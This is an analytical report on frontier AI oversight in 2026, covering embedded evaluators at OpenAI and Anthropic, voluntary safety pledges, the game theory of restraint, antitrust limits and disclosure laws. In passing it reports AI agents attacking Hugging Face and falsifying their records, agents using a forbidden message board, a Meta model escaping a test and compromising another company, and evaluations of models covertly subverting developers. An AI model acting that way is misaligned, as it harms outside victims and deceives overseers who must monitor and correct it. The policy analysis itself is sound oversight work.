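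On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that it offered them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

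Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI to test four claims about "subversion", meaning models covertly working against their developers:

- OpenAI's training did not reward it.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse models' internals during training.

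| Evaluator and host | What it may see | Whom it may speak to | Length of stay | Who controls publication | What it may say about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most systems open to risk assessors; not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Staff generally | Ongoing access pledged | METR, subject to narrow redactions | May publicly dispute them without revealing the content |
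| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a narrow review of chemical and biological risks | Not stated | One review, possibly more | Anthropic must approve | Not stated |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems | Approved staff; others after involving OpenAI | Four months | Apollo, after OpenAI's redactions | May explain how they affect its conclusions |
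| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Not stated | Not stated | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | Not stated |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety documents | Approved researchers | Six weeks | Transluce, after OpenAI's redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Not stated |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models and systems, including training runs | Not stated | Not stated | Goodfire, after OpenAI's redactions | Not stated |

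Apollo's terms include an unusual restriction on what it learns in conversation. If an engineer says that staff routinely dismiss a certain alert, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would learn that something was missing but not what it was. These terms are still better than those of the summer exercise at OpenAI, where METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page internal report but agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose redactions.

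OpenAI has some reason to be cautious about publishing staff remarks. California sued the company around the time of the announcement, and courts can force evaluators to hand over records. A US court earlier ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. But this legal risk is a better reason to check facts carefully than to let OpenAI decide whether to confirm them.

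### Objections to OpenAI's terms

Critics object mainly to the limits on whom evaluators can talk to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none has access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging tool. Internal messages can show what staff said about a problem before they knew an outsider would ask. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI approves individual members of the evaluation teams in many cases.

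The assessments are also narrow in scope. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's work covers less than METR had proposed, and a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on the two agreeing on its scope. A narrow scope can help evaluators reach a definite answer, and Apollo's four claims are specific. But Mowshowitz argues that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had given that check as the main purpose of embedding evaluators.

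Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired are among the sharpest critics. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised them far more. The three may be biased against the company, but the published terms support their main complaint.

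OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads frontier assurance at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Her point is fair for Apollo and METR, which can examine training checkpoints that outside evaluators have rarely seen.

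The lack of a standard is a weaker defence. Even without one, OpenAI could see that six weeks with approved contacts is much less access than an employee gets. Anthropic had shown a month earlier that a developer could offer wider access, though its agreement took some bargaining. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic later became more open. OpenAI's terms may improve in the same way, and Transluce plans a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with deeper access.

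### Five minimum conditions

OpenAI could also have used the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. It has more than 100 signatories, including Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, who signed in a personal capacity. Two of the GovAI paper's authors also signed, so the similarity between the two documents' recommendations is unsurprising.

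The letter asks companies to choose independent evaluators that keep full editorial control and have no significant commercial business with them. Of OpenAI's choices, METR largely meets this standard because it takes no payment for its evaluations. It is less clear that Goodfire does, because OpenAI's own researchers are the primary audience for its work and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, which is reassuring, but its role still looks more like a contractor's than an inspector's.

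OpenAI does better at meeting the letter's condition that companies bring in several organisations with different expertise. But the letter also calls for evaluators to be able to share how their conclusions differ. Since OpenAI has given each organisation a separate task, they will have few chances to disagree about the same evidence. All four work on alignment and related safeguards, so none covers biological risks, for example.

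OpenAI only partly meets the condition on transparency. The letter would allow a time-limited redaction process to protect a few interests, such as privacy and intellectual property, and would give evaluators prompt, unfiltered access to the board. Apollo can discuss redactions, but OpenAI may remove the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about. The announced terms do not mention a direct route to the board.

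They also do not mention the protections against retaliation that the letter calls for, such as limits on lawsuits and secure funding for evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three researchers over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may make current employees more cautious with evaluators.

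OpenAI clearly does not meet the letter's final condition, which is that evaluators have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer, at least on access. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, for example by not holding its shares or receiving its funding. But Anthropic itself chose METR. Amodei's pledge also allowed the company to redact "commercially sensitive" information, and the company gave the same reason for removing much of the best evidence from METR's study of Anthropic's rate of progress. How broadly Anthropic interprets that phrase could matter more than its promise not to use a veto.

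Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs notes that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. A single METR employee found serious flaws at Anthropic in three weeks, so he may be too pessimistic, although finding some flaws is much easier than establishing that few remain.

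### Developers without a known arrangement

No agreement by Google, Meta or xAI to host embedded evaluators is publicly known as of December 2026, though any of them could have one it has not announced. The heads of Google DeepMind and xAI publicly backed the idea in September. Google and Meta had taken part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, and xAI has given METR access and tokens, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but neither arrangement lets evaluators work inside the company.

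Charnock and colleagues warn that, as long as embedded assessments are voluntary, companies that host evaluators take on legal and reputational risks that their rivals can avoid by keeping evaluators out. In August, NPR reported that one of Meta's models had reached the internet from a badly configured test and compromised another company's systems. An embedded evaluator might have found the faulty configuration before the incident, but might also have found other problems that Meta would rather keep private.

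## Why voluntary pledges have not become industry-wide norms

Hosting evaluators, like some other safety measures, can put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals don't do the same. Joint pledges could reduce this problem because they ask rivals to accept the same duties at the same time. AI companies have signed several since 2023, but signing a pledge is not enough to make it an industry-wide norm.

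### Five joint pledges

| Pledge | Who signed or takes part | What it requires | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Test models, protect their weights, report on capabilities and risks | Nobody | No stated penalty |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 | 16 companies at first, including Mistral, xAI and Z.ai | Publish a safety framework; hold back any model whose risks exceed its thresholds | No appointed body | No stated penalty |
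| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework, 2025 | Companies that choose to answer | Answer a questionnaire about managing risks | Nobody verifies the answers | No stated penalty |
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Share information about threats, flaws and dangerous capabilities | The members | Not public |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Run internal controls, with an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them | An auditor that each company hires | No penalty in the Accord |

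The wording of the 2023 White House commitments makes a breach hard to identify. The version that seven companies signed in July covered only models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4. It therefore did not cover a company's next model if that model was less powerful than GPT-4. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

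The companies that signed in Seoul went further, agreeing to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025 and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Outsiders can easily check whether a framework exists. Z.ai, which signed under its former name, Zhipu AI, still had none in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute also urges Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one. Neither company seems to have faced any consequences other than poor grades.

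The G7's Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and the OECD now publishes companies' own accounts of how they follow it. This makes the accounts easier to compare, but no more reliable than the companies' other documents.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information with each other in confidence. In May 2026, the Forum argued that governments should keep information sharing, incident reporting and incident response separate, because companies will share less if they fear that regulators will punish them for it. *Five Things*, from the biosecurity newsletter mattsbiodefense (2026), agrees with the distinction but suggests that the argument also serves to put the Forum's voluntary scheme ahead of regulation. Both the Forum's argument and this criticism may be right. Confidentiality probably makes members more candid, but it prevents outsiders from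 learning whether a member that hides a dangerous discovery faces any consequences.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closest to including outside checks. President Trump called the two-page document morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method. Under the text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". Because the company decides what its controls are intended to do, it could pass with weak controls that work as designed.

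CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that administration officials and the signatories agreed on some dates on 3 December. Each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and "will aim to" have its board committee meet.

Legal risk may explain that cautious phrase. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), warns that regulators or private parties could sue a signatory for unfair or deceptive practices if it breaks its promises. The Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a listed company's departure from its pledge amounted to a material misstatement. This gives the Accord more force than its text suggests, particularly for Anthropic, which is now listed. But it also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because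 it is harder to prove that they broke a vague promise.

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

The best compliance figures are for the 2023 White House commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company gets a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, show that it had done what the indicator describes.

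The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. At least one company earned every point on six of the eight commitments, so most of the commitments were possible to keep and document. At least one company earned no points on five of the eight.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all the points, and the other 11 companies scored zero. Those 11 may still have protected their weights, since they had promised to do so but had not promised to publish how. The commitment also made little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so it is the only one a company breaches just by not publishing.

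The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and each scored at least 60 per cent. Membership may encourage companies to keep their promises. But the members are also among the largest developers, with the most staff to test models and document the tests, and they might have scored just as well without joining.

The same doubt applies to all the commitments, since a company can earn a point for something it was already doing before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, showing what they changed because of it. They also recommend precise wording and commitments tailored to each company's role. Mistral's complaint about the AI Safety Index shows why tailoring is difficult. The company says in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index penalises developers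 that publish their weights, because their customers decide which safety controls to build in. A common rule written for closed models would raise the same objection, and a rule loose enough to satisfy everyone might require very little.

### How the promises to pause changed

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set required safeguards for each level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the old commitment as covering both development and deployment.

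Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the commitment to delay depend on competitors. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out three cases:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It can stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
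- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match them.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could afford to copy, Anthropic will try hard to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commits Anthropic to delay in probably the most likely case, where several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards, or Anthropic can't tell. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which case applies. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which leaves the decision entirely to the company.

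The threshold for "highly capable" is also high. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. METR's central estimate of Anthropic's recent acceleration was also about double, though it covered only well-defined tasks. In July, Anthropic clarified that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It explained that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement and had proved difficult to define. Anthropic's reasoning may be right, but a company can make this kind of change just as a threshold is becoming relevant.

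Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy is that overall risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic admits that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

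*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post whose writer takes significant responsibility for the change, argues that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But it concedes that readers could easily have believed that Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy quotes an earlier essay on such policies, which said that developers would delay "if needed" to put safeguards in place. The commenter thinks it would be odd to read this as having an unstated exception for cases where rivals carry on.

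OpenAI and Google DeepMind have added conditions tied to what other developers do. In 2023, OpenAI said it would continue developing a model only if the model's risk after safeguards was High or lower. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind said it would put a model on hold or take other protective steps if the model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. In the 2025 version, the company said its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

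These conditions have different effects when a company is unsure about its rivals. OpenAI's requirements stay in place unless a rival visibly departs from similar standards. Anthropic's commitment to delay applies only once it has good evidence about its rivals, so it can continue while it is unsure.

Meta said in its first framework, in February 2025, that it would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. The Future of Life Institute counts Meta among the four companies that have since weakened or voided such pledges. Its reviewers accuse them of changing the terms after making the pledges and say this has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They have a point, because a promise to pause is valuable mainly because it holds when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic removed its promise before reaching that point. But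 the companies are also right that one company pausing alone might do little to reduce the total risk. A clearer policy would have specified from the start which actions by rivals would release the company from its promise, as OpenAI's now partly does.

Pledges on military work have weakened in a similar way. The Future of Life Institute reports that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved away from earlier bans on military uses and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. Companies seem to follow each other's policies, but this can weaken norms as easily as strengthen them.

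### When restraint pays

A simple game shows why companies make restraint conditional. Two companies each choose to show restraint or race. The invented numbers below show how much one company values each outcome.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

Suppose mutual restraint is each company's best outcome, worth 4, and restraining alone is its worst, worth 0. Racing is worth 3 if the rival restrains and 2 if the rival races too. If the rival restrains with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing only if *p* is at least two-thirds. A company that thinks its rival is only slightly more likely than not to hold back does better on average by racing.

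Restraint is harder to sustain when there are more rivals. Suppose that a company has five rivals, that each decides independently whether to race, and that if any one of them races, the others will too. The company would have to be about 92 per cent sure that each rival would hold back to be two-thirds sure that all five would.

Verification matters because a rival's word may not raise confidence enough. Suppose a company thinks its rival is equally likely to restrain or race, and the rival then announces that it is restraining. If a restrained rival would always say this and a racing one would say it 80 per cent of the time, the announcement raises *p* from 50 to only 56 per cent. If an inspector would pass 90 per cent of restrained companies and mistakenly pass 20 per cent of racing ones, a pass would raise *p* from 50 to 82 per cent. Starting from even odds, the inspector can make some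 mistakes as long as a pass is at least twice as likely for a restrained company as for a racing one.

If racing against a restrained rival is tempting enough, a company does better by racing even when it is certain the rival will hold back. For example, if the 3 in the table rises to 5, perhaps because the winner expects a lasting lead, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*. This is more than 4*p*, which is what holding back is worth, for every possible value of *p*.

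A penalty can change this. If the expected penalty for racing is 4/3, restraint is again the better choice once *p* reaches two-thirds, and if it is 2, restraint is better whatever the rival does. But if inspectors catch only one in four companies that race, the fine has to be about 5.3, more than the whole prize, to produce an expected penalty of 4/3.

Rivals can also punish a breach by racing in later rounds. Suppose each company restrains itself until it sees the other race, and then races in every round after that. A company that breaks the agreement earns 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 4 in every round. Restraint is the better choice if the company values each round at least a third as much as the one before. If a breach stays hidden for three rounds, that threshold rises to 69 per cent. Slow disclosure therefore makes restraint harder to sustain, and the Medicare breach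 took more than three months to become public. The threat of punishment also fails if a company believes that winning the current round will put it permanently ahead.

We don't know whether 3 or 5 is closer to the truth, and the value may differ between companies. The companies' public statements are little help, because a company that stood to gain 5 would also have a reason to call for joint restraint and then race in secret.

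A company can also restrain itself if it would lose little by doing so alone. With the original payoffs, if restraining alone is worth 1 instead of 0, the company needs only a 50% chance that its rival will join in. If it is worth 1.5, a one-in-three chance is enough. This fits what developers have done. OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks in the summer, and in November Anthropic delayed early training of its next model by six weeks. Neither has promised to stop alone for as long as necessary.

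Amodei thinks responsible behaviour can benefit the company that practises it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and Zvi Mowshowitz sensibly cautions in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise a practice to fit in, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters. Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead on both safety and capabilities encourages rivals to race on both. Recruitment probably helps spread practices that are visible and require little sacrifice, but it is less likely to persuade a company to hold back its best model for months.

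### Proposals for slowing down together

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But no company committed to moving first. According to the Future of Life Institute, a pause would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms.

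Promising to stop only if other developers do is reasonable if stopping alone is the worst outcome. Such promises could even be useful if every developer made one and a trusted body could confirm that all of them were ready, because nobody would have to go first. But the proposals don't name that body, and they leave other important terms open.

| Proposal | What would trigger restraint | Who would confirm it | What would end it |
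|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pause endorsed by the companies | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |
| Anthropic's promise to delay when ahead | A highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival is close | Anthropic | A strong safety argument, or the loss of its lead |
| Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals | Strong evidence that all relevant rivals have contained the risk | Anthropic | Safeguards as good as theirs |
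| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Its own decision | Anthropic | A start date in January 2027 |
| Anthropic's wait before using new models for AI research | The completion of a new model | Anthropic | 14 days |

As long as nobody defines a trigger for the joint pause, a company can endorse it without having to act. Anthropic's promises about competitors are more specific, but Anthropic would judge for itself whether their conditions were met. Its promise to delay when it is ahead also ends when a rival catches up, which may be when the danger is greatest.

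The November measures are modest but much easier to check. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic will use the six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect its model weights. METR's staff inside the company may be able to confirm from training records that it kept to both the delay and the 14-day wait, but that would not show whether either period is long enough. The 14-day wait makes sense only if tests in that time could reveal a problem serious enough to stop the company from using the model.

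Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first and thinks that careful companies can build it safely. In September, he proposed embedded evaluators, which Anthropic could accept alone. He also proposed that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of development together, and that the United States coordinate with China while keeping its export controls. Coordinating with China may be the hardest to achieve, since Chinese developers could think the United States is using the controls to win the race while asking them to slow down.

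In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei assumes good operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. If that assumption is wrong, speed limits might only delay the problem. They would still remove one reason to race, because a law could bind every developer in a country at once and penalize violations, which a voluntary pledge does not do. The law would still need to define precisely what triggers the limits and who adjudicates. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

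### What competition law lets rivals agree on

AI developers that agree with each other to slow development may break the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and European Union law has a similar rule. Courts are especially hostile to agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output. A private agreement among developers to delay their next models by six months could look very much like a limit on output, even if they wanted to make the models safer.

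Safety is not always a good defence against an antitrust claim. In the 1970s, a US engineers' society banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI developers would face the same problem if they defended a joint delay by saying that competition makes them careless.

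A common standard can also break the law if it stops companies from doing better than the standard requires. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million after they agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI companies should therefore agree on minimum safeguards and leave each company free to exceed them.

Competition law allows a good deal of cooperation. A company can make a safety promise on its own, and rivals can generally ask a government for regulation together. Rivals can usually develop common tests through an open process, and they can warn each other about vulnerabilities as long as they don't use the exchange to discuss prices or product plans. In 2014, US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

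It is harder for companies to check whether a rival is racing, because the evidence includes training schedules and release dates, which competitors should not normally exchange. An independent verifier could collect this information from each company separately and tell the others only whether that company had kept to an agreed limit. This would reduce the risk from sharing information, but the limit itself could still be unlawful.

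Penalties are harder still, because if developers jointly refused to deal with a company that broke a safety pledge, it could accuse them of an illegal boycott. So rivals can do quite a lot to raise each other's confidence, but they would struggle to impose the penalty needed if racing were worth 5.

Competition law is a serious obstacle to a private agreement on the pace of development, but it is a weak excuse for most other failures. It did not stop companies from publishing the frameworks they promised in Seoul, and it does not explain why four of them weakened promises to pause that each had made on its own. Companies unsure whether a plan is legal can ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge the plan.

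Even with the White House's support for the Accord, some of what the signatories might agree at their meetings could be illegal. The officials who arranged the Accord are unlikely to sue, but state attorneys general, foreign regulators and private plaintiffs still could. In the United States, private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses. A statute that set the pace would largely avoid this problem, because each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its rivals.

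## What the law requires developers to disclose

The main statutes on frontier AI require developers to explain how they manage the most serious risks, sometimes to the public and sometimes only to a regulator. No law yet sets the pace of development.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first such law in the United States, and it has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. In the European Union, the AI Act covers many of the same companies. Developers can choose whether to sign the Act's Code of Practice, but those that don't must show the European Commission in some other way that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

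### Who must tell whom

The California column below follows the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws. Most of the New York column follows two summaries of the final RAISE Act, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

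| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of frontier models built or operated in New York; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; the strictest duties generally start at 10²⁵ operations |
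| What the public sees | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Safety plan; transparency reports | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where needed to reduce risk |
| What only the authority sees | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | Full safety framework and a report on each model |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
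| Internal deployment | Framework must cover it; summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Incident reports must state whether internal use was involved | Covered mainly for models that reach the EU market |
| Outside checks | None required; companies must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | None required | The Code requires outside testing of models, with exceptions |
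| Whistleblowers | Protection for some employees | No protection in the Act itself | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. It was the first US law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

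The EU could fine a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover up to €600 million, while California could fine it at most $1 million for a single violation. The developer might treat the Californian fine as a small business expense, even if it expected to be caught.

SB 53 requires a public report when a developer deploys a new model, but "deploy" means making the model available to a third party. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing anything about it. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these summaries are exempt from public records requests. Officials might have learned something about Claude Mythos Preview during the six weeks when only Anthropic's staff were using it, but the public would have had to wait for the system card.

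The law is stricter about redactions than many of the contracts that outside evaluators sign. A company that removes information from a published document must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that SB 53's whistleblower rules protect people who tell regulators or their employer about violations of the law, or about dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed agents using a forbidden message board might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who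 report illegal conduct.

### Publishing a policy, following it and meeting a standard

Suppose a company's policy is to test each new model for dangerous capabilities within 30 days of giving it to staff. If the law requires only that the company publish its policy, the company complies by posting it online. If the law also requires the company to follow the policy, testing a model on day 40 is a violation. Neither requirement stops a company from adopting a weak policy. A regulator can object to the 30-day wait only if the law sets its own standard, such as requiring companies to test models before staff use them.

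SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and internal use. The developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards, but the law does not set a maximum level of risk.

Requiring a company to follow its own policy is an improvement on a voluntary pledge, because the state can sue a company that ignores its policy. The company can still weaken the policy if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders might learn about a weaker safeguard only after it has taken effect.

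SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they comply with their frameworks. The ban, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, gives companies a reason to check their public claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

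New York's law does not require third-party audits, though JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes an earlier version that would have required large developers to audit their safety protocols. The law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules, which could make the law more demanding over time. The state will charge large developers to fund the office.

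The AI Act goes furthest towards setting an outside standard for how companies manage risk. It requires providers of the most capable models to test them using state-of-the-art methods, reduce systemic risks and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Code adds detailed steps for doing so. Yet each company that signs the Code defines which risks it considers acceptable, and must justify that choice to the Commission's AI Office.

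Illinois's audits could catch a company that breaks its own framework. But, as with the White House Accord, an auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own rules won't identify rules that are too weak.

### The Hugging Face attack under four laws

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. If the attack had been a "critical safety incident" under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services by 4 August. California concluded that the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold, so OpenAI didn't have to report it (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

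The attack fell far short of both thresholds in the statute's definition. The definition includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The OpenAI agents arguably came close to meeting it, since they had falsified some of their records. But people could easily disagree about what counts as a material increase under the definition.

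Even if OpenAI had filed a report, the public would have learned little from it, because incident reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but only with anonymous, aggregated information about incidents. Officials may pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. The reporting section does not require the developer to tell the victim.

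New York's law was not yet in force. If it had been, its 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July. The shorter deadline would have mattered only if New York defined an incident more broadly than California does. Lawyers at Wiley say the final version of New York's law aligns some key definitions with California's.

The EU's Code suits this kind of incident better. It allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, so a report would have been due at the AI Office by 25 July. But the AI Act generally excludes research and testing on models before they reach the market, and one of the two models that CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes had not been released. OpenAI might have argued that it had no duty to report what this model did, though that argument would have been harder to make about the other model.

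In Illinois, an auditor might have learned about the attack at the next audit, possibly months later. An auditor who examined the security logs might also have found the warnings from May and June that OpenAI's staff had misjudged, which no deadline for reporting incidents could have revealed.

The victim may have had the clearest legal duties in July. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explains that UK and EU data-breach rules apply to an organisation attacked by an AI agent just as they would after any other attack. The law is less clear about who is legally responsible for the agent.

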